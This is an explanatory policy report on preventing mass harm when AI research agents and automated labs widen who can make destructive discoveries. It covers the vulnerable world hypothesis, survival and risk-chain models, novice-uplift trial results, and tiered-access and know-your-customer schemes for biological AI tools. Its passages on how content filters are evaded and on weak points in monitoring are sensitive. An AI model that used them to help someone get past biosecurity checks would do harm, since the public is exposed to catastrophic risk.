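# Governance options when many actors can discover destructive technologies

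## What is the problem, and what are the proposed responses?

Until now, almost no one but states has had the means to kill millions of people. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and heavy industry, and developing the science behind them took large teams of specialists. Artificial intelligence and laboratory automation may lower that barrier, because software and robots now do part of the work that once required trained scientists. The governance problem is how to prevent mass harm when many people could find new ways to cause it, and what a society would have to give up to prevent it.

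### Discovery, building and use

Before a new technology can cause a catastrophe, someone has to discover that it is possible, build it and use it. Destructive discovery means finding a new way to cause mass harm. Copying, building or using a known method is a separate act, and often a different person does it.

The history of the atomic bomb, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), shows that knowing how a weapon works can be far from being able to build one. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. He tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on the subject, but the knowledge spread anyway, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war. A bomb, however, takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. When Bostrom wrote, only nine states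 had nuclear weapons, and no non-state group was known to have ever had one. The scarcity of these materials, along with treaties and anti-proliferation work, had largely kept the weapons from spreading even though secrecy about the science had failed.

Many of today's safeguards work from lists of known dangers. Security software can compare a file with the signatures of known malicious programs, and a company that makes custom DNA can compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. The DNA comparison is part of synthesis screening, in which companies check orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, before making the material. Screening began as a voluntary industry practice in the United States, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues for enforceable requirements there. She says one of the main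 policy challenges is keeping the rules adaptive as technology changes.

A danger can be added to a list only after someone discovers it, and the discoverer may tell nobody. Even when a well-meaning scientist finds the danger first, listing it gives other people a hint about where to look. Szilard faced a similar dilemma, because explaining his worry to colleagues would spread the idea, but he could not persuade them to stop publishing without explaining it. A new method may also require nothing that is on any list. Screeners can look for suspicious properties instead of known names, but broader criteria will tend to stop more legitimate work as well. Lists are still useful against people who copy known weapons, which usually takes less skill than inventing new ones.

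### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper is about whether civilisation could survive a sufficiently bad discovery. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He also points out that we cannot un-invent a technology.

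Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He asks what the American government could have done after Szilard realised this. It might ban nuclear physics outside guarded facilities, but excluded students would speculate about the reason and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover the secret independently. Removing the ingredients would not work either, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under police raids and constant monitoring. In the pessimistic version, societies break into factions and fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

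The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. It holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines that condition by three features of the present world order:

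1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, meaning that they cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out forbidden acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemn.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
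3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

An event counts as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts longer than a decade. Bostrom deliberately sets this threshold below extinction. He wants a level of harm at which even someone who deeply distrusts government surveillance might accept more surveillance if nothing else would prevent the harm.

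The "easy nukes" scenario is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely under the default condition. The less destructive a technology is, the easier it must be to use to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this case qualifies. If the same team could spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, the case would clearly qualify, because one success anywhere would be enough to cause the devastation.

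The paper also covers dangers that do not depend on rare motives. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so, for instance because whoever strikes first in a nuclear war survives. In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act and the harm adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk and its inventors accidentally cause a disaster. Wider access to research tools is most directly relevant to Type-1, although a private group's discovery could also give a state a new weapon.

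Bostrom calls it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but says that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is very hard to refute because it refers only to some set of capabilities at some point, so another safe century would not disprove it. Deciding whether to restrict a particular technology requires a much narrower claim about how soon that technology could arrive, how easy it would be to use and how much damage it could do.

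The urn metaphor also makes inventors seem blinder than they are, as Bostrom concedes. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands might join some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. If there are such clues, a society can slow dangerous lines of research and speed up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. Vulnerabilities can also close, for example when an affordable defence appears. The hypothesis implies that some change in the default condition would be necessary, not that civilisation is doomed.

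### What the machines do in late 2026

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps with little human direction. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes agents from scientific assistants, which help with tasks such as literature search or data analysis under close supervision. An agent may work entirely on a computer. One example, which Ha (2026) presented in October in *The Agentic Scientist*, drafts a task, generates ideas, plans and runs computational experiments, analyses the results and writes the report. A controlling program manages several agents in parallel and checks their work at each stage. Researchers who used a development version as a collaborator had a paper accepted at the ALIFE 2026 conference. According to Ha, a weakness of fully autonomous research agents is that they tend to explore a narrow range of ideas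 and pursue whatever improvement is nearest.

In an automated laboratory, software-controlled machines run the experiments. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, built AutoDNA to turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. Its demonstrations included improving DNA synthesis, and storing a digital message in DNA and reading it back. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, explains that such a system can reduce the practical skill its users need, because other people's expertise is already built into it. He cautions that the demonstrations do not establish that a novice could carry out dangerous biological work, because humans built the laboratory, prepared the reagents and dealt with some equipment failures, and the experiments involved no cells or animals.

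A cloud lab is an automated laboratory where robots and technicians run experiments that remote paying customers send as code. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a university now has one, and that the US National Science Foundation has a test-bed programme to network programmable cloud labs. It also cites a case in which an AI agent learned a cloud lab's scripting language from its documentation and then ran chemical reactions from start to finish. Software can already direct a considerable amount of laboratory work. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran more than 36,000 tests in two months and made a protein about 40 per cent more cheaply than an earlier benchmark.

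Ordinary laboratories may soon become easier to automate. In August, the AI company Anthropic began previewing a shared specification that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) estimates that the specification cuts the time needed to connect such equipment from the usual weeks or months to hours or minutes. If this estimate holds outside the preview, a policy that covers only a handful of large cloud labs will miss a growing share of the equipment that AI agents can operate.

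None of this amounts to a machine that reliably makes discoveries by itself. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found no verified case of an AI agent making a genuinely novel discovery and confirming it experimentally from end to end. In the best-known successes, humans chose the problem and ran the physical experiments. King, however, says his own group's robot, Adam, autonomously discovered new knowledge about yeast through repeated cycles of hypothesis and experiment, in work from 2009. The disagreement seems to come from different views of what counts as an agent and as genuine novelty, since Adam worked on one narrow kind of problem with carefully prepared background knowledge.

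Scientific novelty may be the wrong test for destructive discovery. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues mention a celebrated result in which an AI system re-derived a mechanism that a human laboratory had established but not yet published. This is less impressive scientifically than a new finding, but it suggests that keeping dangerous results unpublished may not contain them, because an AI system could derive them independently.

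Testing is the slow part of discovery, at least in biology. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses about yeast involving 16 amino acids, and researchers then selected hypotheses involving five of the amino acids to test in the laboratory, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate answer at almost no expense. Because a biological discovery generally has to pass through a laboratory, an overseer could check it there, but laboratory checks would miss much of the search for software flaws, which needs only a computer.

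### The proposed responses

Bostrom rejects halting all technological development because he thinks it is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe if it succeeded, since humanity would stagnate permanently. The proposals under serious consideration are narrower and act at different stages.

Developers could restrict who can use AI research agents, for instance through tiered access, which gives users more capable or less restricted tools as they pass stricter checks. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, argued more generally in 2022 for giving people controlled access to AI systems instead of releasing the systems openly.

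Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a term from banking, could require companies that run experiments or make DNA for others to verify who each customer is and whether the order makes sense for them. Bostrom favours leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, and Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a proposal for KYC checks at cloud labs.

Manufacturers could build safeguards into laboratory machines to block or flag dangerous instructions, whoever sends them. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues call for screening and audit at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment, with humans able to override the system.

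Structured transparency means arranging information flows so that an overseer learns only a specified fact, such as whether an order matches a known hazard. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues set out the approach in 2020.

States could also monitor everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it. Bostrom argues that general protection against Type-1 black balls would require this kind of surveillance worldwide, but he does not say whether the protection would be worth the dangers.

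Defensive deployment is based on the assumption that some attacks will happen. It means spreading protections, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software, so widely that an attack does less harm, whoever carries it out. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in 2023 for speeding up the development of technologies that favour defence.

### Three yardsticks

A measure's effectiveness depends partly on whom it stops. A check that stops a lone amateur may not stop a well-funded group, and a state can build its own laboratory. Effectiveness also depends on how long the measure lasts. Restricting an AI model works only until somebody else offers a comparable one, though the delay can be valuable if defences become available in the meantime. Measures that rely on lists may work well against known dangers but miss new ones. Bostrom accepts that targeted measures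 give partial protection against some black balls. Incomplete coverage is therefore no reason to reject a measure, provided that nobody mistakes it for a general solution.

The proposed controls would reduce people's privacy and their freedom to do research, publish it and buy ordinary equipment without asking permission. Nearly everyone affected will be innocent, because very few people want to cause mass death. A fair assessment of a check has to count the students it turns away and the experiments that nobody runs because of it, as well as any attack it prevents.

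Assessing concentration of power means looking at who operates a control and what else they could do with it. King warns that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power even without new regulation, and a licensing scheme could add to this by letting a few companies or officials decide who may do advanced research. Bostrom raises the same worry about world government, which would be a single point of failure that a pernicious ideology or special interest could capture. Power and liberty need separate assessments because a measure can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, tiered access to research agents might barely affect most people's private lives but still let a handful of firms control access to much of science.

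## How does the danger grow with the number of people able to cause it?

How much restriction is reasonable depends partly on how fast the danger grows as more people become able to cause it. In 2017 the physician John Sotos proposed a simple model for estimating this, while trying to explain why astronomers have found no trace of other civilisations. Its two inputs are the number of people able to end civilisation (E) and the probability that each of them does so in a given year (P).

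### Sotos's model

If each of E capable people independently has probability P of causing destruction in any given year, the chance that all of them refrain for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). The median survival time is the y at which this chance falls to one half, which is ln 2 / (−E ln(1 − P)). When P is tiny, −ln(1 − P) is almost exactly P, so the median is about 0.7/(EP) years.

Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate E at about 180,000 people with relevant skills. If each of them has a one in ten million chance of triggering a catastrophe each year, EP is 0.018 and the median survival time is about 39 years. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the median is about 390 years, but no survey could distinguish between two probabilities this small.

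Doubling E halves the median, and the median falls further if E keeps growing. If E starts at 180,000 and doubles every ten years, the median falls from 39 years to about 19 with the higher value of P, and from 390 years to about 48 with the lower value. Making everyone ten times less likely to act therefore adds about 350 years to the median when the number of capable people is fixed, but only about 30 when it doubles every decade.

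Sotos offers this as a reason why we have not detected other civilisations. After 80 median lifetimes the chance of survival has halved 80 times, which leaves about one civilisation in 10^24. The mathematician Joshua Cooper had argued in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) that any species that reaches the space age will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetics, and will then destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. In Sotos's terms, Cooper expects EP to become large very soon. With a billion capable people and a P of one in a billion, for instance, the median lifetime would be about eight months. Sotos's version is easier to argue with, because a critic can say which of the two numbers, E or P, is wrong.

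### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that everyone counted in E already has a working means of destruction. A biologist who publishes on genetics would still have to find a method, build it and use it successfully, so the PubMed figure of 180,000 counts, at best, people who might become capable with better tools. The model also has no separate term for vaccines, police work or clean indoor air, so it can represent them only as a smaller E.

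Splitting P into three probabilities fixes much of this: the chance that a capable person tries in a given year, the chance that the attempt leads to an attack, and the chance that the attack becomes a catastrophe. If these are one in 100,000, one in ten and one in ten, P is their product, one in ten million. Defences can then lower P without changing the number of people who have the skills.

People may also not decide independently. Suppose 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of acting this year. If they decide separately, the chance that nobody acts is 37 per cent. If a shared cause, such as a war, would set off all of them or none, that chance is 99 per cent. Because one catastrophe is enough, attempts that cluster together do less harm than the same number spread over time. Imitation increases the danger, because a publicised attack may persuade people who would otherwise have done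 nothing, which raises P. P is therefore also unlikely to stay constant from year to year.

People differ in how dangerous they are, but this barely affects the result. If two people each have a 10 per cent chance of acting, the chance that neither acts is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If one is harmless and the other has a 20 per cent chance, it is 80 per cent. For a given average, uneven probabilities always lower survival slightly, because a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. With Sotos's higher value of P, the chance of getting through a year is 98.22 per cent if the risk is spread evenly over all 180,000 people and 98.20 per cent if it is concentrated in one person. How the risk is distributed matters far more to the police, who might be able to stop one very dangerous person but could hardly watch 180,000 slightly dangerous ones.

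Uncertainty about P has the opposite effect when P is the same for everyone. Suppose P is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion. The average of the two is about one in 20 million, and putting that average into the formula gives a 40 per cent chance of surviving a century. But the two possible values give 17 per cent and 98 per cent, which average 57 per cent. The results differ because the chance of survival is a convex function of P, falling steeply at first and then flattening out. Putting a single best guess into the formula therefore makes the outlook seem worse than it is. The uncertainty doesn't reduce the actual danger, however, and if P is really one in ten million, the chance of survival is still 17 per cent.

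Real disagreements are about this wide. In a forecasting tournament described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biological-risk expert put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1 per cent. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an exceptional record, put it at 0.01 per cent. The two groups were much closer on a catastrophe short of extinction, at 3 per cent for the experts and 0.8 per cent for the superforecasters.

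### Many weak actors or a few powerful ones

Sotos counts actors without distinguishing a lone student from a government laboratory. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether the many people with few resources or the few with great resources pose the greater biological risk. They model an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. An actor's chance of success at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, from almost zero for the weakest to near certainty for the strongest. They assume that power is distributed across actors according to a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

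A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the number of steps in the chain matters. Suppose 100,000 weak actors and ten powerful ones all try, and that at each step a weak actor has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and a powerful one has a 90 per cent chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
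| 3 | 100 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 5 |

In the full model in *Who Should We Fear More*, too, a powerful actor is the likely source of any attack or accident that happens, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. A machine that takes over several steps leaves fewer for whoever uses it. Weak actors will probably also matter sooner in software than in biology, since an attack on software needs no laboratory.

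When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most. Suppose a novice has an even chance at each of three steps and a one-in-a-thousand chance at a fourth. Making the three easy steps certain would raise the novice's overall chance of success eightfold, while making the hard step certain would raise it a thousandfold. A tool can therefore help greatly with most of the work and still enable few new people to finish it.

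Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, bases his argument on this point. He misdescribes the earlier paper, crediting Sandberg and Nelson with the view that disgruntled graduate students and biohackers collectively pose most of the danger. Their model gives that result only when few steps remain. But he is right that a single dominant obstacle would change which actors matter, and he thinks he has found one.

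Montague's argument concerns pathogens and other organisms that could cause a global catastrophe. Such an agent has to spread by itself, and it is most dangerous when new, because defenders know least about it then. But how well it spreads depends mainly on the environment it enters, which nobody can calculate from its design. A developer would have to test it again after every change, since any change might invalidate the earlier results. Montague expects this to be so slow, expensive and conspicuous that only a well-resourced group acting deliberately could manage it. He thinks more computing power would not help much, because developers lack data about the real world. States mostly have easier ways to make war, so he worries most about ideological organisations that can pool the resources of many members. He recommends that governments put less effort into controlling access to biotechnology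 and more into detecting large secret programmes.

If he is right, the number of people able to cause a global biological catastrophe stays small no matter how good AI research agents become. His argument fits the evidence that testing is the slow part of biological discovery. But he estimates that testing for spread is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and he bases this on reasoning rather than measurement. He also sets known pathogens aside because, he argues, defenders would recognise them and know how to respond. That lowers the danger without removing it, and attacks that fall well short of global catastrophe could still kill very many people. Access controls could be worth having just to guard against those smaller attacks.

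### Discoverers who mean well

Someone who means no harm can still add to the danger by publishing a finding that others misuse or by running a risky experiment. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in 2016 and named it the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people who all want to do good can each take an action alone, and each must judge whether it would do more good than harm. The action happens if even one of them judges that it would.

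Suppose a discovery is too dangerous to publish, and each scientist who makes it has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish. With one such scientist, the chance of publication is 5 per cent. With ten who judge independently, it is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent, and with 50 it is 92 per cent. The chance rises even though each scientist is as careful as before, because the decision falls to the most optimistic person, who in a large group is more likely to be badly mistaken than a person picked at random. Szilard faced this problem when he tried to keep work on the chain reaction secret, since his plan needed every laboratory to agree.

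The three philosophers propose that each person give weight to the group's judgement. If five scientists each have a 5 per cent chance of error and any one of them may publish, the chance of a mistaken publication is 23 per cent. Requiring a majority reduces that to about 0.1 per cent. This works only if the scientists know about one another, and people who discover something separately may not. It also works less well when their errors have a common source, such as advice from the same AI model. If any single person could block publication, the most pessimistic member of the group could suppress useful work.

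### Do dangerous people exist, and could they succeed?

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls the historical record of bioterrorism relatively meagre, and reports that a database of incidents involving non-state groups contained 107 bioterrorist cases at its 2017 update. Most of the life scientists interviewed in Switzerland for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that many of the tools had been around for years, yet research had been misused on a large scale only once, in the anthrax letters of 2001. But their experience comes from a period when people needed years of training to use those tools well.

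The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that a group that wants to kill large numbers of people can also have plenty of money. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. It failed several times to produce biological agents and turned to the nerve gas sarin instead. Righetti reports that the rarity of such attacks is usually explained by their technical difficulty, which causes some people to fail and discourages others from trying. If that is right, E and P are linked, because a tool that makes an attack easier would enable more people and also lead more of them to try.

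Righetti estimates this danger for a narrow case, in which one to five people acting without a larger organisation cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could now engineer a suitable virus (90 per cent range 23,000 to 405,000). He then supposes that AI coaching enables an extra 10 per cent of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Without new safeguards, this would raise the number of capable people to about 981,000, the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI systems also helped people find new dangerous viruses, he would expect 50,000 deaths a year.

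In Righetti's scenario, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because he assumes that the newcomers are less likely to try than trained biologists. Dividing the yearly risk by the number of people gives a P between one and two in a hundred million, close to Sotos's lower value. But this is each person's yearly chance of causing an epidemic, for which the central estimate is 2.5 million deaths. The chance of ending civilisation would have to be much smaller, so even Sotos's lower value looks too high for lone attackers with present tools. Righetti's inputs are largely judgements, and his 90 per cent range for the yearly risk with AI help runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a somewhat lower median, 0.6 per cent.

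Capability is easier to test than motive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the set of core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, or about four people against five. The difference was far from statistically significant. A further analysis found that the AI users had probably progressed further through the intermediate steps, and the team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, adds that they did better on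 16 of 17 comparisons.

The result surprised people who had relied on written tests. One of the trial's researchers recalls, in reflections published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Neither written tests nor computer-based studies of novices, such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), can settle the matter, because someone may answer every question correctly and still ruin the experiment.

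So few people finished in either group that the trial could not detect a small benefit. A rough calculation from the completion rates gives a 95 per cent range from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. That is evidence against a ten-point gain like the one Righetti imagined, at least for the models of mid-2025, although his hypothetical test allows three months and uses people with science degrees. Time could matter a good deal, since by Righetti's estimate only about 8 per cent of people who spend a month on such a project would keep going for a year. An AI system would therefore have to make the work much quicker before it helped most would-be attackers.

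The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and no published laboratory trial of novices seems to have tested their 2026 successors. The trial also measured whether people could do the work by hand. An automated laboratory might remove much of the need for manual skill, though this remains unproven for dangerous work. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues more broadly that the barriers to a biological attack are hard to identify, and that it is harder still to know whether AI is lowering them.

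Some specialists think this focus on individuals is a mistake. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain model. Both complain that the field concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and under-examines states and terrorist groups. The risk-chain model supports their view as long as an attack takes many difficult steps. Righetti accepts part of the criticism. He chose to study lone attackers because they have the most to gain from AI help, but he says that states and larger groups need separate analysis and suggests treating his figure as a lower bound on total biological risk.

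The evidence so far gives reason to worry about capable organisations now, and about individuals as fewer steps are needed to cause the harm. It does not justify treating E = 180,000 as the number of people who could end civilisation today.

### What each response would change

One approach is to work on motives, for instance through mental health care or programmes that draw people away from violent movements. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. In Sotos's formula, halving P doubles the median survival time. The results differ because Sotos assumes a particular level of danger, while Bostrom considers undiscovered technologies whose ease of use nobody knows even to within several factors of ten. Halving the residual would make little difference if a technology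 were so easy to use that the remaining half was still more than enough to cause disaster, or so hard that the whole residual would probably fail anyway.

Under Sotos's formula, halving the expected number of catastrophes over a century makes a large difference when that number is near one. A drop from one to a half cuts the chance of at least one catastrophe from 63 to 39 per cent. A drop from ten to five leaves the chance above 99 per cent, and if the expected number is one in a hundred, the chance is only 1 per cent before halving. If the possible values of the expected number are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over six factors of ten, only about 5 per cent of them are close enough above any given danger threshold for halving to bring them below it. Over three factors of ten, the share is about 10 per cent.

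The six responses mostly leave motives alone and act on the other quantities.

| Response | What it mainly tries to lower |
|---|---|
| Restricting access to AI research agents | E, the number of people with the means to discover or build something catastrophic |
| Checking the customers of experiment services | E, by refusing services to people whose identity or purpose does not check out |
| Safeguards in laboratory machines | The chance that an attempt gets as far as an attack |
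| Structured transparency | The same chance, by helping an overseer notice an attempt without seeing everything else |
| Pervasive surveillance | The same chance, and perhaps the chance that anyone tries |
| Defensive deployment | The chance that an attack becomes a catastrophe |

Well-meaning discoverers can also cause harm by accident. Customer checks meant to catch criminals will pass a respected scientist who is about to make a serious mistake, and surveillance for signs of violent intent will find none. Limits on particular experiments could stop such a person regardless of motive, and defences would still help after the mistake had happened.

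## Can access to AI research agents be licensed or tiered?

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can choose who uses it. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer can check who they are, keep records and cut them off. A developer that publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters) gives up that control, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Tiered access is meant to reduce E in Sotos's formula to the people who pass a check, though E would still include anyone who can borrow or steal their accounts.

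### Designing the tiers

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme for controlling who can use specialised software that predicts or designs biological molecules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published it in January. AI research agents can do more than this software, but a scheme for them would need similar steps.

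The developer first rates the tool by how much it could help with particular kinds of misuse, such as making a pathogen more harmful. The rating goes up if the developer trained or tested the tool on new experimental data, if the tool works across many kinds of organism, or, most importantly for destructive discovery, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature.

The rating then determines who may have the tool, and in what form.

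| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
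| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it |

API users face lighter checks because the host can watch what they do. The model in the level 2 example could turn out to be rated too low. If later experiments showed that its designs worked, its rating might rise, but the developer could not recall the copies it had already handed out. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the field has no established way to assign risk levels and that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment.

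To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. If users must also have a reason for access, the host might hold a video call or look at government identification, and check for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. To show that they have a specific project, users need grant documents or a colleague who can confirm the plans. Even the strictest checks are less demanding than those DNA companies often run before filling a high-risk order. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks because software supplies no physical material.

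That reasoning is weaker for an agent connected to a laboratory. King says the distinctive danger of AI scientists comes from combining knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution in one system. Carter and Butchello likewise say that tools linked to laboratory robots may need extra oversight. A scheme for research agents would therefore have to rate the agent together with the tools it can operate. It could also grant permissions separately, so that a user permitted to have an agent design an experiment would need further approval before the agent orders materials or runs the experiment.

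After granting access, the host keeps logs and looks for unusual behaviour. Query counts alone can reveal unusual use, and software can flag requests for designs related to a dangerous pathogen. The host can then question the user, refuse the request or withdraw access. Carter and Butchello describe many of these monitoring methods as underdeveloped.

### Checking people or checking content

A host could instead admit everyone and block dangerous requests and answers. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that content filters suit biology badly. People can get round keyword filters, and software that compares a design with known pathogens will miss a truly new one. To catch it, a filter would have to predict from an unfamiliar sequence whether it would be harmful, and no current system does this reliably. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*,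 an earlier paper by Feldman and Feldman (2025), also concluded that filters were not enough to catch dangerous synthetic proteins.

If a host cannot tell whether a design is dangerous, it can at least ask whether it trusts the person requesting it. The proposal borrows from the rules against money laundering, under which banks verify their customers and then watch their transactions. It has three tiers, which in this case are layers of checking that apply to the same user:

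1. A researcher applies through an institution, which confirms who they are and vouches for their purpose. The host decides which institutions it trusts, with stricter standards for riskier models, and refuses anyone on government exclusion lists or convicted under biological weapons laws.
2. Software compares the model's outputs with known hazards and flags suspicious ones for a person to review. Someone developing an influenza vaccine could explain why their designs resemble viral proteins. Someone who had claimed to be studying mitochondria would face more questions.
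3. The host looks for patterns over time that do not fit the user's stated purpose. A person has to review the case before the host suspends anyone.

The main penalty is loss of access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people could lose access for all its staff, and hosts could share lists of those they had excluded.

In the February preprint, Feldman and colleagues described their scheme as a shift from inspecting content to verifying users. In the April version, they described user checks as only a supplement to content inspection, which is more accurate because the second tier is itself a content filter.

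Feldman and colleagues show that filters are weak, but this does not establish that checks on users work well. They do not test how many malicious applicants an institution would catch. They point out that payment systems handle enormous volumes despite identity checks, which is evidence that such checks are tolerable but not that they prevent much crime. Universities mostly choose staff for their scientific ability, and a biosafety committee can judge an experiment better than a person's motives.

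Filters also do better on questions written in ordinary language than on new biological designs. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tests whether AI models refuse high-risk biology prompts while still answering harmless ones. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best performers refuse more than 90 per cent of the high-risk prompts. But the testers had to recognise those prompts as dangerous to write them, so the result is weak evidence of how models would handle dangers nobody has thought of yet.

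### The schemes in force

OpenAI already relies mainly on checking users for GPT-Rosalind, its family of life-science research models, which can analyse biological data, plan experiments and help troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the programme opened to US business customers in April and was open to eligible organisations worldwide by September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have procedures for handling misconduct and insider risk, and control who can log in. The application form, *Request access*, also requires a government ID check and basic business information.

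OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more permissive model for approved customers. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and does not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers in real time. The model is still supposed to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI monitors for misuse and can revoke access. Approving the wrong customer is therefore a more serious mistake than with an ordinary model, because fewer barriers remain after approval.

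There are two levels of approval. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research covers frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery customers need a further review to get Research access. A separate programme gives vetted organisations access to OpenAI's general models for biology. Its terms, set out in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, require customers to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

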